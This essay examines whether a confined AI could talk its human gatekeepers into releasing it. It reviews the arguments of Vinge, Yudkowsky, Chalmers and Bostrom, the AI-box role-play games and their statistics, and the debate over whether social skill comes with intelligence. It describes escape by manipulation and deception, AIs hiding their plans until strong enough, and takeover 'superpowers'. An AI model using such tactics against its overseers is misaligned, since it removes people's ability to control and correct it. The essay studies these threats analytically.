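# Could a confined AI persuade its human gatekeepers, and does social skill come with general intelligence?

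## What is the argument that an AI could talk its way out of confinement?

AI boxing is the practice of confining an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text that a few people read. Writers on AI safety have discussed it since the 1990s as a precaution against machines far more intelligent than their makers. An AI takes in information and acts through the inputs and outputs its builders provide, so restricting these also restricts the harm it can do. The people at the other end of the channel are its gatekeepers, a term that covers anyone with the power to release a confined AI or to widen what it may do.

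The best-known objection to boxing is that a very capable AI would persuade a gatekeeper to let it out, however well the builders seal the hardware.

The argument depends on the assumption that an AI good at reasoning and science would also be good at influencing people. General capability is whatever makes a person or an AI good at many different intellectual tasks. Social intelligence is skill at understanding, predicting and influencing other people. An ability is separable from general capability if either can be high while the other is low. If social intelligence is separable, an AI could be brilliant at chemistry but bad at persuasion, and confinement might work.

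### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons that at least look valid, from non-rational persuasion, which exploits the listener's social, emotional or cognitive biases. They define deception as trying to lead someone to a false belief, whether by stating falsehoods or by omitting evidence against that belief.

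Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. It does not require a lie. Suppose an AI's goals would be better served if an engineer connected it to the internet. It could show the engineer accurate results from its safety tests, which would be honest persuasion. It could invent the results, which would be deception and therefore manipulation. Or it could say nothing untrue and keep returning, late on the evening before a deadline, to how badly the engineer's colleagues need the project to succeed. That is manipulation as well, because the pressure has no bearing on whether the connection is safe. (Dassanayake and colleagues use the word more widely, and count bribes, threats and even rational persuasion as manipulation when an AI uses them against its developers' interests.)

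The argument against boxing an AI assumes only that it could persuade a gatekeeper to release it. An honest AI with a good case for release would get out as surely as a lying one, and a gatekeeper who cannot check the AI's reasons will have trouble telling which kind it is.

### Where the argument came from

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early form of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called confinement "intrinsically impractical", disagreeing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of your own time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At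 that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and a two-hour conversation gives the prisoner about 228 years to plan replies.

Vinge's prisoner never has to ask for release. The masters follow the prisoner's advice for their own purposes, which frees the prisoner as a side effect. The prisoner is also a human held by other humans, so the thought experiment assumes that the fast mind understands its keepers. Vinge saw that speed alone could not provide this understanding, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever reach a human insight.

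The argument took its familiar form in 2002, in a short dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky said it arose when someone asked, yet again, why people could not build an AI and just keep it isolated in the computer. In the dialogue, Person1 proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers, who would keep the AI in until they were convinced it was safe. Person2 answers that this might work for an AI duller than a human, but that "humans are not secure" and a "transhuman" AI, one beyond the human level, would just convince the programmers to let it out.

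Person1 does not see how talk alone could make them release the AI "if I didn't want to". Person2 replies that the AI would make Person1 want to, because a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Person1 answers, "I can always just say no", and cannot imagine any words that would change that. Person2 then proposes settling the matter with what became known as the AI-box game, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

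Person1 treats the wish to keep the AI confined as settled before the conversation starts, while Person2 thinks the conversation could change it. Person2 is right that Person1's failure to imagine what the AI could say proves little, since the AI can by hypothesis think of sentences that Person1 cannot. But it does not follow that any of those sentences would persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Person2's only argument that one would is the AI's superior intelligence, and the step from superior intelligence to irresistible persuasion is the one that most needs support.

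In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" arrangement in which advanced AI lives in a simulated world and nothing gets out, and concluded that it is impossible or at least pointless. To be of any use or interest, the AI must have some effect on people, and at a minimum they must be able to observe it. Once they observe it, information has leaked. The creators will presumably also keep control of some way to give the AI more access to the real world, because many of the benefits they hope for depend on that access.

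An AI that can talk to its makers can tell them that, if released, it would cure diseases, end poverty and save people who will otherwise die in the coming days and months. A far more intelligent AI could use human psychology to work out which messages are likely to get it released. Chalmers added that even without direct conversation, an AI with access to human texts could model its observers and behave in ways that lead them to release it. A leakproof box would therefore also have to keep out information about people. Today's language models fail to meet that condition from the start, because their developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing.

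Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape confinement almost certainly would. He thought that confining earlier and weaker systems could give people an initial period to observe them, and would almost certainly be safer than giving them physical bodies.

Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave social skill a place in a wider account of how an AI might take control of the world. Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would matter for such an AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them with their uses:

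| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
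| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Persuading one gatekeeper would take much less than that, so an AI could fall well short of Bostrom's standard for social manipulation and still escape confinement.

Bostrom was sceptical of boxing for the reason Person2 gives, that people would stand between the AI and the world, and people can be manipulated. According to a chapter summary from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he thought perfect isolation virtually impossible because any interaction with a human would compromise it. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review in the magazine Reason, quotes a blunt statement of the argument, "Human beings are not secure systems".

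### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the reasoning looks like this.

1. A boxed AI is useful only if it has a channel to people.
2. At least one person can widen the AI's access to the world.
3. The AI has a reason to want this.
4. The AI's social skill is great enough to bring such a person round.
5. Neither the person's resolve nor the procedures around the person reliably stop it.

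Therefore boxing does not reliably confine a useful and very capable AI.

If Premise 1 holds, a perfectly sealed box is not worth building. *Superintelligence 13*, the same reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on control, notes that the AI must interact with the world to be useful and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. A developer could prevent persuasion by building a machine that nobody consults, but it is hard to see who would pay for one. Short of that, a narrower channel leaves less room for persuasion but also carries fewer useful answers.

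Premise 2 would be false if nobody could release the AI, because there would be nobody to persuade. Chalmers's point about benefits is the main reason to expect that someone could. Yudkowsky's version of the argument assumes a gatekeeper who has both the right and the physical means to release the AI. An AI might also escape by talking to a night janitor with a mobile phone, but Yudkowsky set that case aside as a matter of lax security.

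Many AI systems already browse websites, send messages, and write and run code, so the picture of a boxed AI with one guard at one terminal now looks dated. These systems still work within limits that people set. One person approves a new permission, another audits the system's behaviour, and a third decides whether to deploy the next version. Each of them is a gatekeeper, because each can widen what the AI may do. Dassanayake and colleagues observe that employees remain the ultimate decision-makers inside AI companies, and expect people in many roles and at many levels to deal with the systems.

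A single approval now gives away less than opening a sealed box would, but the AI has many more people to try. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred people can each grant some dangerous permission alone, and that each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of giving way. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives way is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Requiring two of them to agree would lower that chance a great deal, though by less if the same AI makes the same case to both, since their decisions would then be less independent.

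Premise 3 requires that the AI not be indifferent to its confinement, but the AI need not resent it or love freedom. Dassanayake and colleagues call an AI misaligned when it pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. They argue that such a system would probably try to escape its restrictions whatever its goal, because most goals are easier to pursue without restrictions. Good behaviour inside the box is weak evidence against this because, as Bostrom pointed out, an AI that is not yet strong enough to resist its makers might hide its plans until it is. The premise would be false of an AI whose goals really matched those of its keepers, but there would be little need to confine such an AI.

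Premise 4, which concerns ability, rules out a machine that excels at physics but cannot read people. Reading people includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. A persuader must also turn that knowledge into words that move a particular listener. The founding texts offer little direct support for the premise. Vinge and Yudkowsky rely on speed and general superiority, and Chalmers relies on the idea that a superintelligence could reverse-engineer human psychology. Bostrom was more careful. He allowed that AIs might have very uneven skills, but added that one with a strong talent for AI research might use it to build the social skills it lacked. Doubters include the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power, and a blog post, *Levels of superpersuasion*, whose author doubts that great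 intelligence can achieve every goal through one text or audio channel.

The remaining premise, 5, rules out Person1's last defence, "I can always just say no", and also a rule that forbids the gatekeeper to say yes. Some critics think the difficulty is exaggerated. The guide *Superintelligence 13* quotes two of them. The science writer Brian Clegg wanted more thought about simply pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions displeased them. Both remedies may well work on a machine that cannot talk people out of using them. But someone has to decide to pull the plug, and that person is open to the same persuasion as the gatekeeper.

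Yudkowsky's Person2 says that the AI *would* get out, and Chalmers says almost the same of a superintelligence. The case against depending on a box needs only the weaker claim that nobody can be confident the gatekeepers will keep the AI in. Someone can accept this claim and still want the box, as Stuart Armstrong did for AIs that only answer questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), he wrote that people remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering (tricking people into breaching security) and dependence on the machine, but that such an AI is still "strictly safer" than an unconfined one.

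Premises 4 and 5 also depend on each other. A careless gatekeeper might give way to ordinary social skill, while a stubborn one with strict rules might hold out against a persuader better than any human. Experiments can test both premises, and the following sections cover that evidence. Most of it comes from people who had no strong reason to resist, so it is more informative about the AI's skill than about a gatekeeper's resolve. The AI-box games did at least use gatekeepers who had decided beforehand to refuse.

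## What did the AI-box role-playing games show?

People have played the game that Person2 proposes in Yudkowsky's dialogue, usually in a private text chat. AI players have won several times against gatekeepers who felt sure they would refuse to let the AI out, but AI players have also lost, probably more often than they have won.

### The rules

Before the first two games, Yudkowsky and the gatekeepers agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He wrote a full protocol after the second game. It lets the AI player promise the gatekeeper anything within the story but offer nothing in the real world. The only real money involved is a sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI.

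The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by giving them something a real AI could use to get loose, such as a blueprint for a tiny factory. In this respect the game is harder than a real escape, because Vinge's prisoner, who gets free by giving helpful advice, would lose.

Other rules help the AI player. A single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI and may not consult a friend during the game. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee but left them for others to try. The AI player also decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one, and both must treat it as genuine. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. A real guard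 could take the week and ask a laboratory to check the cure.

Gatekeepers may resist however they like, whether they argue logically or illogically, drop out of character or simply refuse, as long as they keep talking until the time is up. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent.

In a July 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky explained that ordinary role-playing should give both sides a fair chance, but his game was not meant to. If the AI player had no chance at all, that "would have been a fair answer". In another message that month, he wrote that the point of the game was to show that people who talk like Person1 are wrong.

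### The games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, and both let him out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

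Higher stakes may explain why Yudkowsky won less often in the later games. In 2002 a gatekeeper who gave in only missed a payment of $10 or $20, while in the later games he stood to lose a large sum of his own. But the opponents had changed too. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing, and he thought the later challengers were merely curious. Chance could also explain the pattern. If three wins and two losses fell at random across five games, the first two would both be wins three times in ten.

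Justin Corwin played the largest set of games, 26 in all, each time as the AI. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, reports that he approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. It says he succeeded in "many - but not all" of the games but gives no exact count.

A forum member called Tuxedage played a series of games in 2013 and changed the rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's protocol let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during the game. Tuxedage banned both, which presumably helps the AI player. The post reports two wins, one as gatekeeper against a player called Fjoelsvider and one as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic.

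Tuxedage then reported two losses as the AI in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. Alexei, the first gatekeeper, worried that an AI player could win by inventing convenient facts, so the two agreed that the gatekeeper would decide what was true in the story. If the AI said that people were dying every day it stayed confined, Alexei could reply that nobody died in this world. The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours without that rule. Tuxedage reported an overall record of three wins and three losses, counting games in both roles, but won only one of the four games played as the AI.

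Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), described giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. They played without money at stake and did not announce the game publicly beforehand, as the protocol suggests.

| AI player | Games | Releases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out |
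| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | 1 | Much larger stakes |
| Corwin | 26 | "Many", not all | No time limit; Corwin approached the gatekeepers |
| Tuxedage | 4 | 1 | Stricter rules for gatekeepers after the first game; in one loss the gatekeeper decided the facts |
| Fjoelsvider | 1 | 0 | Tuxedage as gatekeeper |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | No money; players lived together |

Leaving out Corwin's games, that makes five releases in eleven.

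### What five games can support

Writers on AI safety usually cite Yudkowsky's own five games, and the following calculation assumes that nothing was wrong with them. Let *p* be the chance that a gatekeeper gives way, and suppose that before the first game every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of three releases and two refusals is proportional to *p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. Scaling that curve so that the area under it is 1 gives a Beta(4, 3) distribution, where 4 is one more than the number of releases and 3 is one more than the number of refusals.

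The mean of this distribution is 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57, and its middle 95 per cent runs from about 0.22 to 0.88. So five games are too few to distinguish a persuader who wins a quarter of the time from one who wins five times in six.

Even that wide range makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the five games are alike, that the public record is complete, and that a release means what it appears to mean.

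Yudkowsky's page of rules alone would give a reader a higher estimate, because it lists his two wins in 2002 and he never got around to adding the other three games. Two releases in two games give a Beta(3, 1) distribution, with a mean of 0.75. Later accounts have also tended to omit the defeats, although *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the correct figure of three in five. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wrote that Yudkowsky had convinced his gatekeepers despite a monetary incentive to refuse, and that others had replicated the result. They did not mention his losses. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes him as "often able to convince" his gatekeepers.

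Players may also be less likely to report a dull refusal than a surprising release. One reader of Datawitch's post had "predictably" won as gatekeeper and wondered whether others in that position never wrote it up. Another recalled an easy win against a friend in about 2015. If gatekeepers gave way in one game in five, and every release but only a quarter of refusals became public, 100 games would produce reports of 20 releases and 20 refusals. The release rate would then appear to be one in two.

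Yudkowsky eventually reported all five of his games, so this problem affects his tally less directly. But people pay attention to his games partly because he won the first two. Few people would have noticed an AI player who lost the first game and gave up.

The choice of opponents may also have affected the results. A contributor to a 2011 forum discussion, *AI in a box*, argued that by seeking out people who claimed they would never release the AI, Yudkowsky was selecting for a sympathetic audience, whether he intended to or not. Someone with firm views on how to contain a superintelligence has already thought hard about such machines, and may take the fiction more seriously than a stranger would. But a public advocate of boxing also has a reputation to protect. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so we don't know whether *p* would be higher or lower for an ordinary engineer.

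Yudkowsky let readers decide, based on their own philosophy of science, whether anecdotal evidence is better than none. It is, but the Beta distribution describes one persuader's success with a few people under unusual rules, so it should not be used to estimate how often a real AI would escape.

### The dispute over secrecy

Nobody outside Yudkowsky's games knows why his gatekeepers let him out. He explained the secrecy in July 2002, under the heading *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. If people could read the transcript, he wrote, they would say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He thought they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

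An AI player chooses what to say to a particular person, so a reader who is unmoved by the transcript learns only that a conversation meant for someone else would not have worked on them. One of the players in the 2024 game gave another reason for withholding the transcript, saying that the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy.

But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper gave way for a reason that would apply to a real AI. The critical post *About the AI Box Experiment* argues that a game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message announcing a release. A gatekeeper who cared about AI safety might have agreed to post it because the news would make others take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky would still have persuaded the gatekeeper, but with a reason that would not apply to someone guarding a dangerous AI.

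Yudkowsky has said that in both of the 2002 games he kept to the ban on real-world offers, bribed nobody and used no special trick. His readers have disagreed about whether the ban covers an AI player who only points out what a reported release would do for public opinion. A transcript would show whether Yudkowsky made that argument.

Some critics have wondered whether the games took place at all. Ron Garret, a commenter on LessWrong, remarked that conspiracy theories survive even when data is published, so there is no hope of dispelling one with secret data. Fabrication seems unlikely because many separate people have reported games, including their own defeats. A third person also provided a partial check on Tuxedage's win against SoundLogic by reading the log and confirming that the players had followed the rules.

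A commenter on Datawitch's post proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few set questions about it, such as whether the gatekeeper let the AI out in order to publicise AI safety. The cryptographer Hal Finney had earlier suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was. Yudkowsky added this suggestion to his page. Both proposals would keep the conversation private. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, a contributor called Arenamontanus argued that someone should run the test properly and without secrecy, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

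### "A human did it, so a superintelligence could"

Armstrong argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that if Yudkowsky could talk his way out three times in five, a real AI ought to do much better, since it would resemble a committee of extremely smart and convincing people working together at high speed.

The inference holds only if a release in the game resembles a release in reality, and the pretend stakes make that doubtful. The gatekeeper knows that there is no real AI to release and that giving in means losing only a little money and some pride. A person who would give up $10 after two tiring hours might not give up the safety of the world. The pretence also weakens the temptation, because an imaginary cure for cancer can't help a gatekeeper's dying parent, as a real one might. Datawitch thought the AI player was also handicapped by being an ordinary human and by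 having only a couple of hours to persuade the gatekeeper, whereas a real gatekeeper would have to hold out as a full-time job. On that view an AI player's win is "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could escape, which seems about right.

Armstrong's inference also depends on the AI having at least as much social skill as the human who played it. This is Premise 4 of the argument against boxing. Only experiments with real AI persuaders can test it, because the persuader in these games was always a person.

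### "I would simply say no"

The games are stronger evidence against this reply. McFadzean knew that Russell had released the AI and still said that nothing could persuade him to do so, but then he released it too. Datawitch planned to break character and refuse whatever Ra said, and saw no way to lose. If their reports are honest, people's sincere predictions that they will refuse are not reliable.

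Even Alexei, who won, came to doubt his forecast. Before the game, he gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning because he could not think of an argument that would move him. Afterwards he called that a terrible way to estimate the chance. Tuxedage, who lost, had been 90 per cent confident of winning.

However, many gatekeepers have said no and stuck to it. A commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* thought the original game "trivially easy to win" for any gatekeeper who wanted to. This claim can't be refuted, because anyone who gives way can be dismissed as not having wanted to win. It becomes testable if the gatekeeper stakes enough money in advance. Two readers of Datawitch's post offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk them into a release. An AI player who expected to succeed more than one time in eleven would profit on average by accepting. One of the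 two readers predicted that nobody would. A lack of takers would not prove much, though, because playing the AI is unpleasant. Tuxedage found losing so painful, and some of the permitted methods so distasteful, that Tuxedage raised the price of another game to $3,000, plus $3,000 more for a win.

The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage thought that most people misunderstand what the game demands. In this player's view, they play to prove that nobody can outsmart them, but the skills needed to hold out are "orthogonal to most forms of intelligence", meaning separable from them. If the same is true of the skills needed to persuade, Premise 4 is in doubt.

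## Why might social skill come with general intelligence, and why might it not?

Writers who defend Premise 4, that a confined AI would have enough social skill to persuade a gatekeeper, usually infer this from the AI's general capability. Much of the dispute over that inference took place before there were capable language models to test, so both sides rely heavily on analogies with people and animals.

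### Correlation, causation and transfer

The claim that social skill comes with general intelligence can mean that the two correlate within some group of minds, so that those with more general ability tend to have more social skill. It can mean that general ability causes social skill, so that raising a particular mind's general ability would also raise its social skill. Or it can mean that training transfers, so that an AI trained on mathematics would get better at handling people even though nobody had trained it to.

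Social skill could correlate with other abilities, improve through training in them, or result from general ability, and any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a company builds ten language models and trains each larger one on more text of every kind, including physics and forum arguments. The larger models will probably be better at both physics and persuasion, so the skills will correlate. But extra physics text might not improve a model's persuasion at all, because the model learned persuasion from the forum arguments. Or suppose physics text does improve persuasion a little, but the company gives most of it to the models trained on the fewest conversations. The models best at physics may then be the worst at persuasion, even though the training transfers. General ability could also cause social skill even if narrow training improves neither, just as a year of chess problems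 may improve only a person's chess.

Each claim needs a different test. Researchers can look for a correlation by testing many models on both social and non-social tasks. To look for transfer, they can train one of two identical copies of a model on mathematics and see whether it becomes more persuasive than the other. Causation is harder to establish because nobody knows how to increase a model's general ability without changing anything else.

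### Why the skills might come together

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that charisma is also the work of a brain. He was answering people who doubt that intelligence brings influence, and who often remark that the cleverest people do not run the world. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point: charisma "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". The supplement defines intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice, which includes the power to move a crowd to tears with a speech and the power to reach the moon.

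If a brain produces charisma by processing information, a machine that processes information could produce it too. But an AI that is good at science won't necessarily be charismatic. Brains also recognise faces, and some brilliant people are bad at that. Defining intelligence to include charisma doesn't settle the question, because someone would then have to show that an AI good at science is intelligent in this wider sense.

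The web developer Maciej Cegłowski complained in his talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, or several other things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has supported Yudkowsky's work, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that the best arguments don't depend on ambiguous terms, and that the debate hardly changes if one paraphrases them away. But without the term, the case for Premise 4 is that an AI good at science will therefore be good with people, and that inference needs support.

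MIRI offers some reasons to expect social skill to come with general intelligence. People with more working memory, or who think faster, do better at almost every demanding mental task. Whatever makes humans better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must have evolved for other problems, since our ancestors had no need for marine engineering. On this view, an AI could model people and plan around them as it would with any other system. It could predict how a gatekeeper would reply to each of a thousand possible messages, then send the message with the most promising predicted reply. A reader in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion imagined an AI studying someone's internet activity, and perhaps video of them, to work out what would persuade them, if anything would.

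The submarine example is weaker support than it looks. The problems our ancestors faced presumably included allies, rivals and liars, so humans may have had social skill first and extended some of the same abilities to engineering. An AI that began as an engineer would have to extend its engineering abilities to social skill. Cegłowski also doubted that a sufficiently smart mind can emulate any lesser one, however differently the two are built. This doubt applies less to language models than to the AIs he was discussing, because language models learn from human writing, much of which records people dealing with one another.

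Bostrom argues that even an AI that starts out with poor social skills could use its talent for AI research to improve them. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked whether repeated improvements to an AI's programming ability would also improve its other abilities, such as its grasp of psychology, or leave them far behind. Bostrom's argument does not require social skill to improve automatically, because the AI could work on it deliberately. To do so, the AI would need a reason, data about people, and permission to alter itself or train a successor.

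An AI might also need a lot of hardware to improve itself. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) pointed out that if AI improves far more through extra computing power than through better algorithms, an AI's ability to improve itself might depend mainly on acquiring resources, which confinement is supposed to prevent. Bostrom's argument is therefore most worrying when developers assign a confined AI to AI research, because the work gives it code, computers and permission to experiment.

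### Why they might come apart

Cegłowski imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could not pick the cat up, and however well he understood feline behaviour, he could not talk it into the carrier. An AI on a server would have no body, so it too would have to get what it wanted by talking. Cegłowski added that if the gap in intelligence were big enough, the AI might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like a cat.

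MIRI replied that, given time, one could train the cat with rewards, and that humans are easier to influence with words than cats are. People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone with only a text channel can persuade, hire or blackmail them. This seems right, because the cat can't understand Hawking's arguments, but a gatekeeper who reads the AI's messages could understand them and be swayed.

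Cegłowski's talk contains some evidence for MIRI's side. He called himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and said that a radio show he heard on late drives home used to convince him that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also said that many believers in superintelligence are so clever that they "can argue you into the ground". But he borrowed a defence from the writer Scott Alexander, who had found several crackpot histories convincing until he noticed that they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of such arguments. A gatekeeper who reasons this way can refuse an AI's requests even after losing every debate with it.

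Barak and Edelman were sceptical of social manipulation as a superpower for a similar reason. They wrote that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how quickly the benefits of greater intelligence diminish. The child is the better example because children understand words. But the adult struggles partly because they have nothing to offer that is as good as the toy, whereas a very capable AI might have a great deal to offer a gatekeeper.

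Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence must bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their command of the physical world. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Davis replied that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to people as people do to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it compared to people more as an elephant does to a mouse. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he added that Neolithic villagers could still kill a modern genius who turned up among them.

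Bensinger thought the elephant was a poor comparison because an AI's advantages could be far larger. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than humans could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. He suggested comparing the AI to a different time traveller, one who goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want and could conceivably come to dominate the period.

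Bensinger's traveller can win people over with technology that visibly works. Davis's genius has to make himself understood in an unfamiliar language and culture before somebody decides he is dangerous, and knowing physics won't help him much with that. Thinking faster may not help either. Davis noted that a machine that runs ten times faster does only what the slower one would do in ten times as long, and more thinking won't give an AI a fact about a gatekeeper that it cannot infer.

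However, Davis was arguing against the idea that an AI could overpower eight billion people, which is a harder task than persuading one, and he did not say that an AI would be socially inept. He thought a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, because an AI that came across as amoral would be at a great disadvantage. Davis found this reassuring, since he could not see why it would be hard to make an AI follow a morality it understood. Bensinger answered that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them.

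### Long plans and slow lessons

Barak and Edelman granted that AIs would surpass people at processing information, but argued that this advantage shrinks as plans get longer. They compared planning to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but its lead shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead, until neither does better than the seasonal average. A plan that runs for years and depends on many people's choices is similarly unpredictable, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. They expected AI to have a much greater advantage in work that someone can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software.

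If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI would have little advantage in a scheme to win over a whole company across several years. But getting one engineer to approve one permission this afternoon is a short task with an obvious result, the kind of work at which they expected AI to excel. They also listed marketing among the fields in which AI would overtake people. One reader of the essay objected that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none could.

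Social skill may also be slow to learn. A chess program can practise by playing against itself, but an AI learning what persuades people has to practise on people, who read and reply at their own pace. Cegłowski similarly argued that an AI's development "will necessarily take place on human timescales", because the first AI will have only humans to interact with.

MIRI answered that an AI can pool experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will see 100,000, about as many people as use Britain's National Health Service in 3.6 hours. A system trained on a year of the service's data would gain the equivalent of 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. The same goes for conversation. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day, a person who has ten a day would need about 270 years to match one day of its practice.

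A language model is also trained on a huge amount of human language. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and that future AIs would train on about a trillion. That is half a million years of reading and listening (they wrote five million, apparently by mistake).

But a written record shows only how someone responded to what was said, not how they would have responded to different words. Barak and Edelman pointed out that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. They also argued that a reward at the end of a long series of actions teaches a system very little when every step could lead to a dead end, because the system rarely reaches the reward. Suppose each message has a 5 per cent chance of ruining a persuader's prospects. About 36 per cent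 of 20-message conversations would avoid this, but only about one in 28,500 campaigns of 200 messages would.

An AI could practise on simulated people instead of real ones, though this helps only as far as the simulations respond as real people would. The objection that an AI would lack the feedback it needs to learn social skill is therefore weak for short exchanges with ordinary users, where feedback is plentiful. It is stronger for a months-long attempt to persuade someone with good reason to refuse, because developers will have few examples to train on.

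### What a correlation among humans can predict

Psychologists can measure how closely social skill follows general ability in people. A simple model shows what such a measurement would imply:

S = r·G + e

Here S is a person's social skill and G is their general ability, both in standard deviations (SD) from the human average. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within 1 SD of the average. The correlation between S and G is r, and e is everything else that affects social skill, such as temperament and practice. We assume e averages zero and is unrelated to G.

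If r were 0.3, for example, someone 4 SD above average in G, a level about one person in 30,000 reaches, would have an expected S 1.2 SD above average (0.3 × 4). Someone with that S would be more socially skilled than about 88 per cent of people, and might be a good salesperson but not an irresistible one.

Individuals would vary a lot around this figure. For S to have an SD of 1, e must have an SD of √(1 − r<sup>2</sup>), which is about 0.95. If e also follows a bell curve, about one in ten of these exceptionally able people would be below average in social skill, and about one in 600 would be at least 4 SD above average in it, roughly fifty times the rate in the general population.

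With bell curves, the model also works in reverse, so people 3 SD above average in social skill would on average be only 0.9 SD above average in general ability. This helps to explain why the most influential people are seldom the cleverest. Barak and Edelman cited cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance examinations that show a similar pattern. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 SD above the mean and members of parliament 0.7. Doctors averaged 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argued that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 SD above the mean.

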